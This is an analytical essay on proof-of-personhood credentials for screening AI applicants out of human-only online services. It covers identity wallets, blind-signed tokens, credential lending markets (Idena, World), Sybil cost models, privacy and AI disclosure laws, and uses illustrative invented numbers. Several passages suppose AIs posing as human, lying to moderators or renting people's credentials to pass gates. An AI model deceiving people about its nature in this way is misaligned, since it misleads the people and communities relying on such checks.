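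Government credentials may soon reach more people. According to Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026), every EU member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds one official set of identification data per person. A small server can't easily use it to screen users, because only registered organisations may request these data from a wallet. Sites that receive the data in the ordinary way can also recognise the same person and share information about them.

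Porcelli therefore proposes putting one registered issuer between the wallets and the websites. The issuer checks a person's wallet once per period and signs at most k tokens without seeing them, using a blind signature. The person spends one token at each site visit. The site can verify the signature, but the site and the issuer can't tell from the token whose it was, even if they work together.

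Cloudflare and Apple already use such tokens under a standard called Privacy Pass, but their issuers confirm only that somebody solved a challenge or owns a genuine device. The rest of the system has to wait for the wallets. Even then, the limit of k tokens would be weak, because the current wallet design lets a user hold several pseudonyms at the same issuer and collect k tokens with each one.

### Humans who have no credential

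World has credentialed 17.9 million people, roughly one in 450 worldwide, so the lack of its credential is almost no evidence that an applicant is an AI. It becomes stronger evidence as more people get one. The table again uses invented numbers. It assumes 900 human and 100 AI applicants, and 15 of the AIs have obtained a credential.

| Humans with a credential | Ratio for an applicant without one | Gatekeeper's best response to them | Humans shut out | Average payoff |
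|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.82 | admit | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.47 | admit | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.35 | refuse | 270 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.12 | refuse | 90 | 0.75 |

At this prior the gatekeeper needs a ratio of 0.44. Once about 62 per cent of humans have a credential, the gatekeeper does better to refuse everybody without one, and about 340 people who used to get in with a blank form lose access at once. Further growth in credentials helps most of them, but makes those still without one look more suspicious. In the last row, 90 humans and 85 AIs lack a credential, so a human without one would need other evidence with a ratio of about 3.8 to get in.

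Adler and colleagues describe a similar effect for AI agents. If trustworthy agents can easily prove that a real person backs them, others will suspect the agents that don't. To limit the harm to humans, the researchers suggest requiring credentials only for extra features, not for the basic service. The table shows why a gatekeeper might abandon that policy when most people have a credential.

A credential requirement would exclude some groups more than others. Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. But they argue that credentials could give access to people whom existing digital identity systems exclude, if issuers accept other kinds of proof.

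A shared credential also makes each refusal more serious. Suppose five gates each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of humans. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one person in 100,000. If they all rely on one issuer that fails to enrol 10 per cent of people, all five will refuse one person in ten. A second issuer with different requirements would help many of the people the first fails to enrol.

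### Selling and lending a credential

The cryptography shows that a device holds a valid key, but a person can let an AI use the key. Suppose an operator offers somebody a price m for this. Let c be the chance that they are caught, L what they lose if they are, and w the value of what they give up by not using the credential themselves. The person profits from the deal if

m > cL + w.

The operator will pay up to v, the value of access, so a deal is possible whenever cL + w is less than v. If access is worth $2 and a person with no other use for the credential has a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $20 to stop the deal. If the credential opens 50 such gates, the penalty must be at least $1,000.

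Unlinkability protects honest users' privacy, but it also makes such a penalty difficult to impose. A gatekeeper who catches an AI using a borrowed credential has only a nullifier that is meaningless on other sites and that the issuer can't trace, so the gatekeeper can ban the lender only from its own site. This deters people who want to join that site, but someone who never intended to join loses nothing and will lend the credential for a small payment.

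Adler and colleagues argue that a limit of one credential per person makes selling less attractive, because the seller gives up their only one. The argument is good for outright sales but weaker for loans, because someone who lends a credential for use on one site gives up only their own place at that site.

The best evidence about lending comes from Idena, a blockchain network that set out to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes, to make it hard for one person to run many accounts. Bots did not manage to create fake accounts during this period.

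The network also discouraged sales by locking 20 per cent of an account's rewards. Anyone who still had the key could withdraw them, and doing so cancelled the account, so buyers had reason to fear that the seller would take the money and destroy the account. Operators got around this by forming ongoing relationships. At best, they paid people to keep solving the puzzles while the operators controlled the accounts.

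The rewards were only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every one to three weeks. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40 per cent of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19 per cent. The network had verified real people, but many of them did not control their accounts.

If AIs had run all of those controlled accounts and applied to a gate as often as the other members, the posterior probability that an Idena account holder was human would have been at most 0.6. A gatekeeper with a threshold of 0.8 would have refused every account holder. The study may overstate the problem for other credentials, because Idena paid its members, which gave operators a ready income. However, an operator who values access can provide the money instead. One of the researchers founded Idena and two hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

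World has had similar problems. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* relays a report that fraudsters offered iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30, although it was unclear whether the scans were genuine. The company denied having a black market problem but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. The Block reports that someone who sells their World ID can reclaim it with a second scan. Like Idena's locked rewards, this makes a purchase risky for the buyer, though an operator who pays by the week avoids most of that risk. World acknowledged that such measures aren't a complete safeguard.

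Requiring official documents doesn't avoid the problem. TechRadar's *Like selling your virtual soul* describes an operation in which people in Latin America and eastern Europe willingly sold their identity documents and photographs of their faces. Checking for forgeries doesn't help, because the documents are genuine.

### When extra identities are cheap but not free

If people will sell or lend their credentials, an operator can have as many identities as it is willing to pay for. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, study this case, which lies between free identities and a strict limit of one. In their simplest example, participants share a reward R in proportion to the number of identities each one presents. A player with x identities, facing y identities of other players, earns

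Rx/(x + y) − cx,

where c is now the cost of each identity. A site that hands out a limited number of concert tickets by lottery is in much the same position.

With R = 10, c = 0.1 and y = 3, one identity earns 2.4 and two earn 3.8. The player does best with 14, which earn about 6.8. The cost per identity would have to rise fifteenfold, to 1.5, to make a second one unprofitable. A small cost therefore limits how many identities an attacker uses but doesn't prevent the attack.

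If all four players can buy identities, each ends up with about 19. Each still gets a quarter of the reward but keeps only 0.6 after paying for the identities. Doubling the price would roughly halve the number of identities but leave total spending about the same. Raising the price mostly helps whoever sells the identities, unless it becomes high enough to make extra ones unprofitable.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna propose shrinking the total reward as more identities appear. If identities are free, the share per identity must fall by at least half with each added identity, or a player could gain by adding a second. Ten honest people would then share less than 2 per cent of the original reward, so this protection can leave humans worse off than the attack would.

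The price of bought credentials also depends on supply and demand, as Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note. In the earlier example, an actor needed 226 identities to make the gatekeeper shut out 900 humans, which cost $2.26 at one cent each. Suppose instead that the cheapest seller asks for one cent, the next for two cents, and so on, and that every seller is paid the same price. That price would have to be $2.26 to attract the 226th seller, so the identities would cost about $511 in total. At $30 each, they would cost $6,780.

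These prices would deter an actor who wants to annoy a small server, but perhaps not one who wants to influence an election. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that personhood systems limit the creation of new identities but don't necessarily make it more expensive to keep using influence after admission. The paper's guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

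### Privacy and the issuer's power

A person who wants to speak anonymously may not trust a promise that nobody can trace their credential. The cryptographic proof doesn't hide their internet address or browser, so sites can still use these to track them. Enrolment can also require sensitive data. Biometric Update reported that in October 2025 the Philippine privacy authority ordered World's developer to stop processing data in the country, and that World planned to appeal.

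World has given people tokens for iris scans. EPIC's *Paying for iris scans* objects that a market in personal data allows repeated exploitation, for example when the first buyer resells the data without the person's knowledge. Paying people to enrol spreads credentials faster, but it also attracts people who have no use for a credential and would readily lend it.

Adler and colleagues reply that the realistic alternative may be worse. If AIs overwhelm the internet, websites might demand identity cards and link people's legal names to everything they do. A personhood credential would give a site less information. Porcelli analyzes how much privacy would remain if the state itself ran the issuer. The state would know who had collected tokens and how often, but could not tell from the tokens where people had used them. A network observer would still see which addresses visited which sites.

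The issuer also gains power over people, because it can refuse to enrol them. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. In Porcelli's design, the state can cancel a person's identification data, which stops them from getting new tokens once the current ones expire. An issuer can also abuse its position by signing tokens for machines. Every gate that trusts the issuer would then admit those machines until the gate removed the issuer from its list.

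Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits, a governing body with diverse members, and a choice of issuers. Choice protects people from any one issuer, but it also increases the number of credentials for sale. If a gate accepts credentials from five issuers, one person could get a credential from each and lend them to five AIs.

### Duties to disclose

A law can try to make AIs identify themselves, so that fewer gatekeepers need to ask humans for proof that they are human. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

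The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, but Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* describes Article 50 as largely untouched. The main exception concerns a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), generators on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

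California's bot law, passed in 2018, is narrower. It covers bots that mislead people in the state about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence a vote. An AI that lies to a moderator only to get an account may fall outside it.

In the access game, a disclosure duty reduces the payoff from posing as human. It deters an AI's operator if

chance of detection × fine ≥ gain from posing.

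Detection has to lead to an actual fine, so the gatekeeper or a regulator must find out who runs the AI as well as recognise that it is an AI. The gain is how much more posing as a human would bring than declaring itself an AI.

This example uses the earlier gate with p = 0.5, a detector that catches 70 per cent of posing AIs, and labelled accounts for AIs that declare themselves. A labelled account is worth 30 cents to an AI, and full access is worth $2. We assume that one in 100 posing applications leads to a fine. The table shows the equilibrium for fines of several sizes.

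| Fine | AIs that pose | Humans admitted | Gatekeeper's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75% | 45% | 0 |
| $15 | 75% | 68% | 0 |
| $100 | 4% | 95% | 0.43 |
| $200 | none | 100% | 0.50 |

The $15 fine, like a slightly better offer of limited access, lets more humans in but doesn't reduce posing or help the gatekeeper. If the fine is above $30, an AI no longer gains by posing and hoping the detector misses it, and posing becomes rare. Posing stops when the fine is above $170, because it wouldn't be worthwhile even if everyone who claimed to be human got in.

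These thresholds depend on the chance of detection. If better imitation reduces it from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the $170 threshold rises to $1,700. The law is therefore weakest against the AIs that are hardest to recognise, unless investigators can find their operators another way, such as by tracing payments or using informants.

Realistic fines also won't deter some operators. A regulator can't collect from someone it can't identify, someone in a country that won't cooperate, or someone with no money. To deter a fraudster who expects to earn $10,000 from one account, the expected fine must be about $10,000, so with a one per cent chance of detection the fine itself must be $1 million. Fines may not deter someone who wants to damage a community regardless of profit.

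A law that only some operators obey can still help everyone else at the gate, because the gatekeeper can tolerate 25 AIs posing as human for every 100 real humans. If the AIs that ignore the law each do twice as much harm as the average AI, the gatekeeper can tolerate only 12.

### Whether "human" is the right property to test

Many applicants are a mixture of human and AI, although the access game treats the two as separate types. Adler and colleagues imagine a man named Bob who lost most of his speech after an illness and now uses an AI version of his own voice on the phone. Companies that screen out artificial voices keep rejecting him. A detector would be correct to label his voice AI-generated, but the company would still be refusing a human. A credential could help Bob because it doesn't depend on how he speaks.

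A personhood credential could also help an AI that acts for somebody. World has introduced AgentKit, which lets verified humans delegate to AI agents, according to DL News. Axios reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on ways to confirm that a person approved an AI's action. Such an agent doesn't need to pretend to be human, but it might pretend to represent a person who doesn't exist. Adler and colleagues propose that the agent prove a credential holder backs it. If the agent misbehaves, the gatekeeper could then ban that person from sending other agents. But the credential doesn't reveal who the person is, so a victim who wanted to sue would need another way to identify them.

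Porcelli goes further and counts a visit by any program using a person's tokens as a visit by that person. The site can't distinguish between a person who is reading, one who has sent an assistant, and one who has rented the tokens to a stranger. A valid token therefore shows only that a person has vouched for the visitor, not that the visitor is human.

Whether this is enough depends on what the gatekeeper wants to prevent. Suppose that a share g of credential holders at a gate are AI agents and the rest are people acting for themselves. A person still brings a benefit of 1, and an agent brings a benefit of a, which may be negative. Admitting credential holders is worthwhile on average if

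(1 − g) + ga ≥ 0.

In a ticket sale, the harm comes mainly from buyers who use thousands of identities. An agent that buys one ticket for one fan does no harm, so *a* is at least 0 and the seller can admit every credential holder. The important safeguard is the limit on purchases per person, which the nullifier enforces whether a person or an agent fills in the form.

On a dating site, members want to talk to a person. If each agent does as much harm as an ordinary AI, a is −4, and the site can admit credential holders only if at most one in five is an agent. The site can't tell from the credential how many are agents, because a member can hand the conversation over to one after registering. It again has to look at behaviour, for example by noticing accounts that are active at all hours, as Adler and colleagues suggest.

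The datasci.social rule "Only human users" could have either purpose. If the moderators mainly want to stop mass automated sign-ups, allowing one account per credential would largely achieve that, even if some members let an assistant post for them. If they want members to know that a person wrote what they are reading, they would also have to ban undisclosed assistants and keep checking accounts after admission.
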